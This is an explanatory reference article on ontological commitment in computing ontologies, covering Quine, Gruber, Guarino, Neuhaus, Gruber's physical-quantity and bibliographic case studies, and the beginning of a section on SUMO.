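# Ontological commitment in engineered ontologies: how designers' purposes enter a formal vocabulary

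## What an ontology is in computing, and what it means to commit to one

In computing, an ontology is a formal vocabulary for describing some part of the world. It consists of classes and relations, together with axioms, which are logical statements that rule out some interpretations of the terms. Hospitals use ontologies to code diagnoses, chemists use them to classify compounds, and programs that would otherwise use their own labels can use them to exchange facts. People build an ontology for particular uses, and anyone who adopts it accepts its assumptions about what exists. This acceptance is called ontological commitment, a term that computer scientists took from philosophy and whose meaning they changed.

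### Quine's criterion

In *On What There Is*, the philosopher W. V. Quine (1948) gives a test for what a theory requires to exist. He starts from an old riddle, in which someone who denies that Pegasus exists seems to have to refer to Pegasus to deny it, and so to admit that in some sense Pegasus is. Quine solves it with Bertrand Russell's theory of descriptions, which turns an apparent name into a claim about variables. "Pegasus does not exist" becomes, roughly, "nothing is the winged horse that Bellerophon captured", in which no word names a horse. A theory's commitments therefore come from words like "something" rather than from names. Logicians write "something" as a bound variable, the x in "there is an x such that". A theory is committed to exactly those entities that its bound variables must be able to refer to for the theory to be true.

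A theory that includes "there is an x such that x is an electron" is therefore committed to electrons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ontological Commitment* gives this example and adds that such commitments are usually to a kind of thing, so "there are elephants" requires at least one elephant but no particular one. In Quine's examples, "Some dogs are white" requires white dogs but not a further entity, whiteness, while "Some zoological species are cross-fertile" does require species, which are abstract, unless the sentence can be paraphrased to avoid them.

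The criterion identifies what a theory assumes, but doesn't settle whether to accept the theory. Quine recommends tolerance in making that choice. A scheme of momentary sensations and a scheme of physical objects are each simple in their own way. Purposes already play a part in Quine's account of choosing among theories, since the essay's last sentence ties the choice of standpoint to "our various interests and purposes".

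Quine also distinguished a theory's ontology, the things that exist according to it, from its ideology, the concepts it can express. Adding a relation between things already in the ontology enriches the ideology without expanding the ontology. This distinction matters for engineered ontologies because many of their designers' decisions add only to the ideology.

### Gruber's definition

The computing sense of "ontology" came from attempts to make programs share knowledge. A program that reasoned from stored facts was expensive to build, and it could seldom use another program's facts because the two ran on different systems and represented things differently. Gruber (1993), in *A Translation Approach to Portable Ontology Specifications*, proposed that such programs share a vocabulary without sharing their inner workings. He defined an ontology as "an explicit specification of a conceptualization".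 A conceptualization is the set of objects and relations that someone presumes to exist in an area of interest. It is a simplified view of the world that people want to represent "for some purpose", so the definition involves purpose from the start. *Rethinking meaning and ontologies from the perspective of ontological units* (2025) traces the field's most cited definition to Gruber. That definition is a later expansion, which also requires the specification to be formal and the conceptualization to be shared. The underlying notion of an object was broad. The 2025 paper quotes Michael Genesereth and Nils Nilsson, whose 1987 textbook Gruber drew on, as counting "anything about which we want to say something" as an object.

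Gruber wrote that, for a program, what exists is exactly what it can represent. A definition in his format has a name, text for human readers, and axioms. One example is "connects", a relation for models of engineered devices. Its axioms require that both things it relates be components and that neither be part of the other. The accompanying text describes it as the most general connection between two components.

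Gruber treats commitment as an agreement about how a vocabulary is used. He imagines a planning program, offered over a network, that takes descriptions of events, resources and constraints and returns a schedule. Before anyone can use it, developers and users have to agree, for example, that time consists of points and durations and that events allocate and produce resources. A program commits to the shared vocabulary if its observable behaviour (the input it accepts and the answers it gives) is logically consistent with the definitions. It need not answer every question that the vocabulary can express, or store its knowledge in any particular way. In *Toward Principles for the Design of Ontologies Used for Knowledge Sharing*, Gruber (1993) uses the same notion and describes ontologies as designed artifacts that should be judged by their purpose. In a footnote to the earlier paper, he concedes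 that the programmers are really the ones who commit.

A billing program can commit to an ontology of accounts, in Gruber's sense, without anyone holding a view on whether accounts are real. But whoever uses the ontology accepts its limits. If the agreed vocabulary describes time only as points and durations, the program cannot represent a fact about time that fits neither form.

Guarino, Carrara and Giaretta (1994), in *Formalizing Ontological Commitments*, found both senses unsatisfactory. They thought Gruber's was too tied to particular words, since an English vocabulary and an Italian one should be able to share a commitment. They thought Quine's was too weak, because it leaves out distinctions that a theory takes for granted. Their example is "there is an x such that x is an apple and x is red". Logic treats the two predicates alike, so it does not settle whether x is an apple that happens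 to be red or an instance of redness that happens to be an apple. People have no doubt that it is the first, because "apple", unlike "red", gives them a way to pick out and count things.

Quine's test seems too weak here for a simpler reason. Most axioms in engineered ontologies are universal statements, such as "every dog is an animal" or "no component connects to its own part." These stay true even if there are no dogs or components, so by Quine's criterion they commit their user to almost nothing.

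### Guarino's formal account

Nicola Guarino, of Italy's National Research Council, gave the computing notion of an ontology its best-known mathematical form. Guarino (1998), in *Formal Ontology and Information Systems*, begins with a fault in the textbook definition of a conceptualization as a pair ⟨D, R⟩, where D is a domain of objects and R is a set of relations on D. Each relation is a set of pairs or longer tuples. Guarino illustrates the fault with blocks on a table. With just two blocks, a and b, the relation "on" is the set {(a, b)} when a sits on b, and it is empty when a is moved back to the table. By the textbook definition, this move changes the conceptualization, even though the meaning of "on" stays the same.

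The repair is to bring in the other ways things might be. Alongside the domain D, Guarino takes a set W of possible worlds, each a complete state of affairs for that domain. For the two blocks there are three: both on the table ($w_0$), a on b ($w_1$), b on a ($w_2$). A conceptual relation is then a function that assigns to every world the set of tuples that stand in the relation there. That set is the relation's extension at that world. In symbols, for a relation among n things,

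$$\rho : W \to 2^{D^n}.$$

The conceptual relation "on" maps $w_0$ to the empty set, $w_1$ to {(a, b)} and $w_2$ to {(b, a)}. This function stays the same however the blocks are arranged, whereas the relation in the textbook version changes with the arrangement. A conceptualization is now a triple ⟨D, W, ℜ⟩, where ℜ is a set of conceptual relations.

To add language to this account, suppose a logical language has two names, "a" and "b", and one predicate, "On". An ordinary model of that language assigns an object to each name and one fixed set of pairs to the predicate. An ontological commitment, in Guarino's sense, assigns the predicate a whole conceptual relation. The intended models are the ordinary models that match the commitment at some single world, meaning that the names stand for the right objects and every predicate has the extension that its conceptual relation has at that world.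 An ontology is a set of axioms designed so that its models match the intended ones as closely as possible. Its models usually include unintended ones too, because the right axioms are hard to find and sometimes not worth the effort.

For two blocks, we can count how close it comes. There are four ordered pairs, (a, a), (a, b), (b, a) and (b, b), and the extension of "On" could be any subset of them, so with no axioms there are 2⁴ = 16 possible extensions, including one in which each block rests on itself. The axiom of irreflexivity, that nothing is on itself, rules out the pairs (a, a) and (b, b), leaving the 4 subsets of the other two. Asymmetry, the axiom that if x is on y then y is not on x, rules out the case in which each block is on the other, leaving 3. (Asymmetry alone would have left the same 3, since taking x and y to be the same thing gives irreflexivity.) These are exactly the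 extensions at $w_0$, $w_1$ and $w_2$, so by Guarino's standard the axioms look completely successful.

The trouble is that "is heavier than" also passes.

| Extension | Read as "is on" | Read as "is heavier than" |
|---|---|---|
| empty | both blocks are on the table | the blocks weigh the same |
| {(a, b)} | a is on b | a is heavier than b |
| {(b, a)} | b is on a | b is heavier than a |

The axioms do not distinguish between the two columns, but the conceptual relations differ. Let a world settle both the arrangement and the comparison of weights, which gives nine worlds. In the world where a sits on a heavier b, "on" yields {(a, b)} and "is heavier than" yields {(b, a)}. The two functions disagree at that world and elsewhere, although they have the same three values overall, and the axioms can restrict only the values. Guarino makes the general point that a set of intended models is "only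 a weak characterization" of a conceptualization, one that excludes absurd readings without really giving the meaning of the words.

Adding blocks and axioms rules out some unintended readings of "on". In a tower of three, a is directly on b and b is directly on c, but a is not directly on c. "Heavier than" doesn't fit this pattern, because if a is heavier than b and b is heavier than c, then a is heavier than c. But "stands directly behind, in a queue" still fits. Guarino suggests adding locations to the domain and deriving "on" from where the blocks are, so that every model includes the information about which world it describes. Such an ontology takes longer to build and is harder for a program to reason with, and for many purposes people who already agree on what the words mean can use a coarser one.

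In practice, what an ontology's axioms mean depends largely on the words used in it. Neuhaus (2018), in *What is an Ontology?*, compares an axiom stating that biology and chemistry have no instances in common with one stating the same of dogs and German shepherds. The two axioms are logically the same, but any reader can see from the English names that the second is false. If the names are replaced by P and R, the axiom is no longer about anything until comments explain that P and R stand for dogs and German shepherds. Neuhaus therefore counts the vocabulary and the annotations (labels, comments, examples) as parts of an ontology along with the logical theory. If a comment calls the German shepherd a popular breed of dog while the axiom says the two classes share no instances, no automatic reasoner will detect the conflict, because the axioms by themselves are consistent.

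### Neuhaus's objections

In 2009 Guarino published a refined version of the definition with Daniel Oberle and Steffen Staab. Neuhaus had long thought it the best definition available, but in *On the Definition of 'Ontology'* (2017) raised six objections to it, three of them technical.

One problem is that the definition fits only first-order logic, while people write most ontologies in the Web Ontology Language (OWL), whose models have a different structure. Under a literal reading, no OWL model is an intended model, so the set of intended models is empty and the theory that best matches it is a contradictory one. A separate notion of conceptualization for OWL would fix this, but it would give up the idea that concepts do not depend on the language, which explained how the Latin "feles" and the German "Katze" can mean the same thing.

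Another objection concerns the requirement that the models approximate the intended ones "as well as possible". If someone adds a missing axiom, the new version approximates them better, so the old version did not do so as well as possible and was never an ontology. Few existing ontologies would qualify by that standard. But the argument reads the phrase as a condition on the result, and the definition requires a theory *designed* so that its models approximate well, which could describe an aim. Neuhaus notes that the 1998 definition lacks the phrase. This is true, but a little earlier in that paper Guarino asks for axioms whose models approximate "as best as possible", then immediately allows for ontologies that fall short. *A Computational-Hermeneutic Approach for Conceptual Explicitation* (2019), which adopts the definition, says only "approximates".

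The remaining technical objection, which is harder to answer and also applies to the 1998 version, is that all intended models share one fixed domain. For an ontology of subway systems, that domain would have to include every possible passenger, so "there are at least 7.5 billion things" would hold in all intended models and would belong among the axioms. No one building a subway ontology intends to assert that. The block example has the same flaw. The count from 16 to 3 kept the domain at two objects throughout, so a perfect match would need a further axiom that exactly two things exist.

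The philosophical objections are about what a conceptualization is. The 2009 paper places conceptualizations in people's minds, but Neuhaus replies that nobody's mind contains all the possible states of a subway. He also argues that people's concepts don't determine what falls under them. He knows that aspens and birches are different trees, but he can't tell which is which in a forest. Uncertainty about which possible world he is in doesn't explain this, because studying the leaves would improve his conceptualization without changing which trees count as birches. These two objections weaken the psychological claim more than the mathematics. Neuhaus grants that possible worlds are useful for studying meaning, though he thinks they are a poor model of people's ability to classify things.

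His last objection bears most directly on designers' purposes. Large ontologies have many authors, and no single person has a conceptualization that covers the whole of the Gene Ontology, a vocabulary for what genes do, so there is no one conceptualization for its axioms to specify. In a reply that Neuhaus prints in a footnote, an anonymous reviewer suggested that the conceptualization might be collective, produced by the interaction of many minds. Neuhaus finds the idea interesting and asks how such a conceptualization would relate to what each person thinks. In the 2018 follow-up, he proposes that an ontology can correctly specify several conceptualizations at once, provided that it contradicts none of them and that each thing it asserts is true on at least one. Contributors may even disagree, as long as the ontology asserts nothing on the disputed point. If that is right, a large ontology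 may well reflect several purposes, some more strongly in certain parts than in others.

Even so, Borgo and Hitzler (2018), in *Some Open Issues After Twenty Years of Formal Ontology*, describe Guarino's account as fairly well accepted in formal ontology, though still under debate. Outside that field, people use "ontology" for any logical theory that has a hierarchy of classes and is written in a language such as OWL.

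Despite the objections, axioms narrow the possible interpretations of a vocabulary but don't determine a single one, and people supply the rest of the meaning. That broad account is enough for this report.

### Competency questions

A builder has to know when to stop adding axioms. Uschold and Gruninger (1996), in *Ontologies*, describe a range from loose natural language to "rigorously formal" theories with proofs of their properties, and the right point on it depends on the use. The usual test of fitness for a use is a list of competency questions, which the ontology must be able to express and answer. Michael Grüninger and Mark Fox gave the method its standard form in the 1990s at the University of Toronto, where they were building TOVE, a set of formal models of business enterprises. The builder starts from an organization's problem, writes down in ordinary language what people with that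 problem would ask, and takes the ontology's terms from those questions. The builder then restates the questions formally and adds axioms until the answers follow. If a term is missing, the builder will be unable to state some question in the vocabulary, and if an axiom is missing, some answer will not follow.

In the blocks example, someone programming a robot arm wants to know whether anything is on b, and which blocks the arm can lift without toppling another. Given the facts about a particular table, the relation "On" is enough to answer both questions. A haulier wants to know which block is heavier, but the same ontology cannot express that question. Its builder left weight out because they had no need for it, and the omission doesn't make the ontology false. The test covers only the questions on the list, which come from whoever has the problem. Passing it also doesn't show that everyone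 reads the terms the same way, since a user who took "On" to mean "is heavier than" would get answers that are just as consistent.

### Where a purpose can show

If the questions come from a use, that use should leave traces in the terms the ontology includes, what its definitions mention, and what it leaves to primitives. This three-part division is this reference's own.

The choice of terms is the most visible of these and perhaps the easiest to misread. Designers who leave out weight are not denying that blocks have weight, but a program confined to their vocabulary cannot take weight into account. Restoring weight as a relation between blocks would add no new object to the domain. In Quine's terms, it would change the theory's ideology but not its ontology, so a list of the entities to which the theory is committed can leave out the designers' purposes entirely.

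Definitions can be more explicit about purpose. The definition "a block made of granite" refers only to an object and its material, but defining "counterweight" as "a block that someone uses to balance a load" also refers to a user and a use. A block can stop being a counterweight without changing in any other way. Such a term names a role, a way of classifying a thing by its circumstances or use. Guarino expected roles like "spare component" to appear mostly in what he called application ontologies, which are the kind most closely tied to one domain and one task, well below the general categories of an upper ontology. Twenty years later, Borgo and Hitzler found that the distinction between domain and application ontologies had largely fallen out of use. Within a single application, a thing tends to have the same role in every case, and builders stop seeing a difference between the thing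 and its role. Borgo and Hitzler also report that ontologies made for one viewpoint or purpose are hard to adapt to another.

A primitive is a term without a complete formal definition, whose meaning rests partly on documentation and human convention. "On" and Gruber's "connects" are both primitives. The axioms for "connects" give necessary conditions for two components to be connected, but two components in separate crates meet those conditions as well as two bolted together. The reader learns the difference from the name and the comment. Ontolingua, the system Gruber built to translate ontologies between formal languages, translates the axioms and passes the comments along without analysing them. If a comment on "On" explained that one block must rest on the other firmly enough for the arm to let go, people reading it would learn that purpose, but it would not affect the program's reasoning.

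A restricted AI, meant to act and have knowledge only within a limited domain, lacks the general knowledge about people that helps other systems interpret requests in ordinary words. Someone therefore has to state its task in a task language, a formal language for specifying what to do or what counts as success. The terms of that language form an ontology with its own purpose. The agreed terms for Gruber's planning program already include "preferences" over states, with no indication of whose preferences they are.

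## Gruber's ontologies of physical quantities and bibliographic references

Published ontologies seldom include their discarded drafts, but Gruber's *Toward Principles for the Design of Ontologies Used for Knowledge Sharing* does. Gruber presented the paper at a workshop in Padua in 1993 and published it in a journal in 1995. He takes an ontology of physical quantities through three versions, criticizing each draft, and then works through an ontology of bibliographic references, where the same criteria lead to different choices. Because he gives a reason for every change, a reader can check whether the reason is a fact about the world or a use he had in mind.

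### The five criteria

Gruber wants objective grounds for choosing one representation over another. He takes them from the purpose of the finished artifact, and rejects "a priori notions of naturalness or Truth" as a basis. For ontologies that programs will use to share knowledge, he proposes five criteria:

- Clarity: a definition should convey the intended meaning of its term. Designers should write it as logical axioms where they can, prefer a complete definition (conditions both necessary and sufficient) to a partial one, and document every term in ordinary language. A social situation or a computational need may be the motive for defining a concept, but the definition itself should not depend on either.
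- Coherence: whatever follows from the axioms should agree with the definitions, including the informal ones in comments and examples.
- Extendibility: users should be able to define new terms for special uses out of the existing vocabulary, without revising any existing definition.
- Minimal encoding bias: designers should not choose a representation merely because it is convenient to write down or to implement, since the programs that share the ontology may store things in different ways.
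- Minimal ontological commitment: the ontology should make as few claims about the world as will support the intended sharing. Designers achieve this by choosing the weakest theory, meaning the one that allows the most models, and by defining only the terms that the programs need in order to communicate.

Gruber argues that clarity is compatible with minimal commitment, even though a clear definition narrows the possible readings of a term and a weak theory leaves many open. He says that clarity concerns the definitions of terms, while commitment concerns the conceptualization they describe. In his view, once designers decide that a distinction is worth making, they should define it as tightly as possible. He wants to keep commitment low because he assumes that a program has to be more complex to honour a larger commitment.

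### Physical quantities

Engineers describe devices with equations such as f = kx + c. A trained reader knows from context which letters are constants, whether a letter stands for a force or a length, and what units the author assumed. A program lacks that background, so Gruber and his Stanford colleague Greg Olsen built a family of ontologies that let engineering programs exchange equations with this information stated explicitly. They had to remove ambiguities such as the one in the word "quantity", which engineers use both for the length of a piece of railway track and for the symbol X in an equation about it. In the ontology, a physical quantity is the length itself, however anyone measures or writes it.

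Version 1 of Gruber's ontology of physical quantities is a straw man. It defines a physical quantity as anything with a magnitude and a unit, where the magnitude is a double-float (a computer number format with a fixed number of bits) and the unit is the metre, second, kilogram, ampere, kelvin, mole or candela. Anything that meets this condition is a quantity, and nothing else is. Gruber grants that the definition is consistent and simple enough to be clear. But double-float concerns how computers store numbers and has nothing to do with lengths, so he calls it encoding bias and asks for real numbers instead, even though every program has to approximate them. He sees encoding bias in the list of units too, since what people mean by a length doesn't depend on any particular set of units.

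The list also breaks the extendibility criterion, and Gruber's argument for this explicitly depends on how the ontology will be used. Engineers in different fields work with different units, and the purposes of the ontology "do not sanction a preference for one standard". A laboratory that reported everything in the seven listed units would have no reason to object to the list, but few laboratories could manage with it, because it contains no unit of speed and the definition provides no way to derive one from metres and seconds.

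Version 2 turns magnitudes and units into classes that users can add to. Every real number is a magnitude, but Gruber deliberately leaves the definition incomplete because companion theories will add vectors and tensors. He chose extendibility over the clarity of a complete definition, so nothing in the basic theory stops someone from counting a colour as a magnitude. For units, he provides a multiplication and a power operation. Metres per second is then the metre multiplied by the second to the power −1, and a user can define a quantity of 10,000 metres per second, which Gruber names REAL-FAST.

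Once users can add units, they can add feet and yards, and a fault appears. In Version 2 every quantity still has one unit of its own, so

$$\text{unit}(6\ \text{foot}) = \text{foot}, \qquad \text{unit}(2\ \text{yard}) = \text{yard}, \qquad \text{foot} \neq \text{yard}.$$

The function "unit" gives different results for 6 feet and 2 yards, so the axioms imply that they are different quantities. Yet they are the same length, and the ontology is supposed to be about lengths. An automatic reasoner would not detect this error, because the axioms are consistent with one another. They are incoherent only in Gruber's sense, which is that they imply something untrue in the conceptualization. As he notes, no machine can check for that. People have to derive consequences and examine them. Version 1 contained the same mistake, but it did no harm there because each of the seven units measures something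 different, so no length could have two descriptions.

Gruber traces the mistake to the programming habit of treating an object as a bundle of stored values, and he later counts the number-and-unit pair as another case of encoding bias. But whether it is a mistake depends on what the ontology is for. An archivist of old surveys may need to know that one surveyor wrote "6 feet" and another "2 yards", and pairs of numbers and units describe those entries correctly. Gruber needs the length that both entries describe, because his programs calculate with it.

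Version 3 takes the unit away from the quantity and makes magnitude depend on the unit in which someone asks for it. If L is the length in question, then

$$\text{mag}(L, \text{foot}) = 6, \qquad \text{mag}(L, \text{yard}) = 2.$$

This stops the proof, because L no longer has a unit of its own. 6 feet and 2 yards can now be equal, but the axioms that Gruber prints don't imply that they are. Those axioms would also allow a length that measured 6 in feet and 17 in yards, and only the definitions of the particular units rule that out. In a later revision, which he mentions in a footnote, units are themselves quantities and can be multiplied by numbers. If a yard is 3 × foot, the equality then follows directly, since 2 × yard = 2 × (3 × foot) = 6 × foot.

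So far, a program could still request the magnitude of a length in seconds. Gruber treats this as a failure of clarity, so he introduces physical dimensions such as length, time and velocity. Every unit and every quantity has exactly one dimension, and a quantity has a magnitude in a unit only if their dimensions match. He says that this adds constraints without changing the ontological commitment, since it only makes explicit what everyone already understood. That is hard to reconcile with his own account of commitment. The new axioms rule out models, which makes the theory stronger, and they add "physical dimension" as a new primitive class. By Quine's criterion, too, a theory committed to units is now also committed to dimensions. Gruber seems to be comparing the axioms with what engineers already believe. By that comparison, dimensions add no commitment, but only because the intended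 users are engineers.

He does acknowledge an increase in commitment with the last axiom. Until then, the theory gave conditions that must hold if a quantity has a magnitude in some unit. The final axiom guarantees that the magnitude exists whenever the dimensions agree:

$$\dim(q) = \dim(u) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{mag}(q,u)\ \text{is defined}.$$

Gruber accepts the extra claim because it makes unit conversion possible. Yves Peligry, also at Stanford, wrote a conversion program that relies on it. Other programs send the converter a quantity and a unit, and it returns the quantity's magnitude in that unit. The axiom guarantees that this magnitude exists, but the conversion factors come from separate ontologies that define systems of units, such as the SI (the international system, which includes the metre and kilogram). The converter checks whether those definitions are enough to calculate the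 magnitude. Programs that use different units can therefore share the core theory and leave the arithmetic to the converter. A program can even use the fact that a length has some magnitude in a given unit without having a definition of that unit.

The intended use also determined how finely the ontology distinguishes quantities. Engineers measure the frequency of a vibration in hertz and the activity of a radioactive sample in becquerels, and both units are "per second". Gruber's axioms give the two quantities the same dimension, so a program may compare them. Hall's *The Problem with ‘Dimensionless Quantities’* describes an extreme case, in which many different kinds of quantity share the SI unit "one" and so can't be distinguished by unit. QUDT, a widely used ontology of units, therefore has "quantity kinds" as well as dimensions. The *Commons Quantities and Units Ontology* (2025), from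 the Object Management Group, a software standards body, can map directly onto QUDT. Dimensions are enough for converting units and for catching an equation that adds a length to a time.

Temperature is harder to handle because the unit systems that Gruber describes build their units by multiplication and powers. This works for his example of the kelvin and Rankine scales, which both start at absolute zero. It can't convert 20 degrees Celsius to 68 degrees Fahrenheit, because that conversion also requires adding 32. Hall (2023), in *Modelling Expressions of Physical Quantities*, makes the general point that equations between quantities cannot relate scales with different zeros.

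### Units as conventions

Gruber leaves "unit of measure" as a primitive, and in a footnote he distinguishes two reasons for leaving a term primitive. Designers could complete the definition of "magnitude" whenever they liked, for example by making it equivalent to "real number". But terms like "unit of measure" have to get their meaning from human interpretation, since "the meter is a unit of measure purely by convention". Adding dimensions in Version 3 gave units a necessary condition but did not complete their definition.

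This seems to conflict with the requirement that definitions be independent of social context. The formal definition of a unit meets that requirement only because it leaves out the social fact that makes something a unit. Even an ontology of lengths and masses relies on human practice to settle what a metre is.

The convention is plainer in the revised ontology, where units are quantities. *Ontology Reuse and Application* (Uschold, Healy and colleagues, 1998) summarizes the ontology's definition of a unit as a physical quantity "used as a standard amount of something". On this definition, being a unit is a role that a quantity has. The length we call a metre would be the same length if nobody measured with it. The paper adds a formal difference, that units always have positive magnitudes, but this doesn't distinguish them from other positive quantities, such as the length of a table.

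Uschold, Healy and their colleagues at the aircraft maker Boeing tried to use this definition in a small program that decides how many holes to drill in an aircraft panel, and of what size, to save weight at an acceptable cost. The program represented a panel's weight as a bare number, as engineering software usually does, so it could neither convert units nor detect an equation that mixed dimensions. To add these abilities, they took the quantities ontology from Gruber and Olsen's *An Ontology for Engineering Mathematics* (1994), left out what they did not need, such as tensors, and translated the rest by hand into the language of their own tools.

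Uschold, Clark and colleagues reach a favourable verdict in *An Experiment in Ontology Reuse*. They found nothing "over-specific to a particular context or task", and judged that writing the content themselves would have taken significantly longer. Their difficulties were with the primitives. The definition of a unit was circular, and they had to make educated guesses about what it meant. One of their proofs failed because the ontology had no axioms for some terms it treated as primitive, so they wrote the axioms themselves. They don't call the omission an error, since the original designers had no theorems of this kind to prove.

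Their own purpose then shaped the ontology in a small way. They represented each dimension as a list of four exponents, one for each basic dimension: length, mass, time and money. Velocity, for instance, is (1, 0, −1, 0), or length to the power 1 and time to the power −1. Money isn't a dimension in physics, but the program had to account for the cost of drilling, and the ontology was flexible enough to include it.

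Other groups extended the ontology just as easily. *Extensions to ENGINEERING MATHEMATICS*, part of an ontology of materials, defines the dimension of area as length squared and that of pressure as force over area, without changing the existing definitions. Borst (1996), in *Mathematical Ontology*, found the ontology "perfectly suited" to describing the mathematics of physical processes. This is good evidence that it can be extended, though all three groups were modelling physical or engineering systems, which Gruber and Olsen had designed it for.

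### Bibliographic references

The second case study serves programs that translate between bibliographic databases, format reference lists and search catalogues over a network. The data that they exchange are strings and numbers: a title, some names, a year. Yet the ontology also contains documents, authors, publishers and points in historical time. A reference describes a publication and belongs to a document, which is the thing that people read. The year in a reference r comes from a chain of functions:

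$$\text{ref-year}(r) = \text{year}(\text{publication-date}(\text{document}(r))).$$

A bibliographic reference is linked to its document, the document to the point in time when it was published, and that point to a whole number of years in the Christian calendar.

Gruber asks why programs that never reason about authorship or publication should have to commit to authors and publication dates. He answers that they may need to catch errors and to compare dates of different precision. Two papers in the same edited collection must have the same publisher and year, and designers can state that rule only if both references lead to a single document. If one database has "1993" for an article and another has "March 1993", the strings differ, but both can correctly describe the same point in time. Requiring every date to have a day, a month and a year would not help, because the data may lack that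 precision. It would also be encoding bias, because the requirement would come from a file format.

The bibliographic ontology includes strings and numbers, rather than leaving each program to store names and dates in its own way, because people cite works by name and year. These conventions are part of the subject the ontology describes, though Gruber insists on keeping them apart from the things they identify: "Names don't write; authors do!" For many other subjects, he would leave such identifiers out. The number that identifies an employee in a company's database is an artifact of the database, and putting it into a shared ontology would be encoding bias.

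A number on a conventional scale therefore counts as bias in the ontology of physical quantities but as subject matter in the bibliographic one. Fixing the metre in the definition of length was a fault, because a track has the same length in any unit and engineers want to share the length. Bibliographers also share the year itself, such as 1993. Gruber avoids tying the ontology to one calendar by including both the time point and the function that maps it to a year. A program that works with the Chinese calendar can read the Western year and convert it. Gruber suggests that if a journal dates an issue "Summer 1993", someone can add a function from time points to seasons.

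The seasons are a less tidy example than Gruber suggests. He defines a time point as the same for all observers, but July 1993 was summer in London and winter in Sydney. A function that takes only a time point and returns a season must therefore follow one hemisphere's convention. Years have a milder version of this problem because the new year starts at different moments in different places. Cataloguers can ignore a discrepancy of a few hours, so a designer working for them can ignore it too.

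A change to a single axiom about authors' names can affect both what the ontology can represent and how programs can use it. In his other 1993 paper, Gruber defines an author as a person who has created at least one document and has exactly one author's name, which is the person's real name. He points out that this rules out pen names. However, it lets a program use an author's name to look up the same person in address books, company directories or other databases, and linking such databases was one of the ontology's stated uses. The program can also stop searching once it has one name, since there are no others to find.

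In the design paper, Gruber reports revising an early version of the ontology, probably this one, to allow several names for one author. Pen names are the official names on the publications, so a catalogue that listed the author of *Middlemarch* only as Mary Ann Evans would not match the title page, which has George Eliot. The revision also allows the author to be an agent other than a person. The stricter definition is useful for tracing the writer, while the looser one is useful for finding the book.

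The ontology's definition of "reference" also includes a purpose, but only in the comment. According to the comment, a reference uniquely identifies a publication and provides the information needed to retrieve the document. The axiom requires only that a reference have a document and a title. An entry that gave only the title "Collected Poems" would satisfy the axiom, but a librarian could not tell which of the many publications with that title it referred to.

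These decisions also show that facts still constrain Gruber's ontologies, despite his rejection of "Truth". He compares his ontologies with LILOG and Penman, which others had built for processing natural language and which therefore had to account for the distinctions found in language. For his own, he writes, being a good model of the world "was not the dominant criterion". Yet he rejects Version 2 because 6 feet and 2 yards are the same length in the world, and he would reject a rule that authors have permanent, unique names because everyone knows it to be false. The purpose of an ontology determines which facts matter, and the coherence criterion then requires the ontology to agree with them. An ontology doesn't have to include authors' names, but if its designers want to record the names that appear on books, they have to allow for pseudonyms such as George Eliot.

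### Minimal for which use?

Gruber's criterion is to make the least commitment "sufficient to support the intended knowledge sharing activities". Without the words after "sufficient", an empty ontology would meet the criterion best, since it contains no claims and allows every model. Whether an ontology makes the least commitment therefore depends on its intended uses, which the designers choose. Two groups with different uses in mind could follow the criterion perfectly and produce different ontologies, neither with weaker commitments than the other.

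While every part of Boeing's panel program assumed the same units, a bare number was enough to represent a panel's weight, and a theory of dimensions would have been excess commitment by Gruber's standard. When the engineers wanted conversion and dimensional checks, the smallest sufficient ontology grew to include quantities, units and dimensions, although nothing about the panels had changed. Similarly, a program that only prints reference lists can use strings, but it needs the concepts of document and time point when someone wants it to catch inconsistent entries.

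The criterion also limits how much an ontology claims, but not what it makes claims about. The bibliography ontology contains people, their names and their pen names, and Gruber can still defend it as minimal because its users need to find out who wrote what. His modular design also lets users leave out parts they don't need. For example, a program that handles only ordinary numbers can commit to the basic theory of quantities without the theory of tensors. But someone still has to decide where to divide the modules by guessing which parts people will want separately.

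In a later interview, *Tom Gruber in AIS SIGSEMIS Bulletin* (Gruber, 2004), Gruber put even more weight on purpose. He said that if he could restate his definition of an ontology, he would emphasize that people design ontologies. He thought designers who accept this can worry less about whether an ontology is right and concentrate on making it useful. "Every ontology is a treaty", he said, among people with a common motive for sharing. On this view, a minimal ontology contains only the agreements its parties need for their purposes.

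Grüninger, Aameri and colleagues, in *Foundational Ontologies for Units of Measure* (2018), also claim minimal ontological commitment for their rival treatment of units, but by this they mean that it adds no classes except units of measure to an existing upper ontology, TUpperWare. They object that Gruber and Olsen treat dimensions as things in their own right. In their own treatment, "length" corresponds to a set of axioms and isn't an entity that a variable could stand for. Aameri, Chui and colleagues (2020), in a longer version of the work, say that existing ontologies of units often carry "questionable ontological commitments".

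Their strongest criticism is that existing ontologies have no axioms connecting a measurement with the physical object measured, so nothing formally ties a mass of 3 kilograms to a particular panel. In their own ontology, matter constitutes the panel, and the panel's mass is the mass of that matter. Engineers who exchange equations can usually do without such axioms because they already know what the symbols refer to.

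Grüninger and his colleagues also deny that units can be multiplied, partly because a metre times a metre is not a length. This objection seems less damaging to Gruber, because in his ontology the product of two units is another unit, which need not have the same dimension. The objection has force only if each dimension has a separate theory, as it does for Grüninger and his colleagues, and multiplication has to stay inside that dimension.

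Their ontology adds few new classes, but its users also have to accept the upper ontology to which those classes belong. Each unit of measure comes with six sets of axioms. The axioms for mass involve chunks of matter and the relation by which matter constitutes an object, and they imply that if a piece of matter has smallest chunks, those chunks all have the same mass. Anyone who already uses TUpperWare has accepted much of this and has little more to accept. An engineer who wants to convert feet to yards has to accept far less with Gruber's version, even including its dimensions.

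## SUMO, an upper ontology merged from existing ones

An upper ontology provides general categories for tasks its designers may never hear about, so if any engineered ontology could be free of its designers' purposes, it would probably be an upper ontology. The Suggested Upper Merged Ontology (SUMO) is a good test case because it is large and public, and old versions of its definitions survive. Ian Niles and Adam Pease, of the software company Teknowledge, first released it in December 2000. In the same month the IEEE, an engineering association that publishes technical standards, approved a project for a standard upper ontology, and Niles and Pease proposed SUMO as its starter document.

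*Towards a Standard Upper Ontology* (Niles and Pease 2001) lists three intended uses for SUMO. People building new databases could define their terms using a common vocabulary, owners of old databases could map their data to it just once, and ontologies for particular domains could exchange facts through the terms they shared. Cyc, a commercial ontology that had been in development for fifteen years, already met many of these needs, but its owner had published only a small part of it. SUMO therefore had to be free, and it had to be acceptable to engineers, philosophers and information scientists. The need to satisfy all three groups seems to have shaped its upper levels more than any single use did.

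### How Niles and Pease merged their sources

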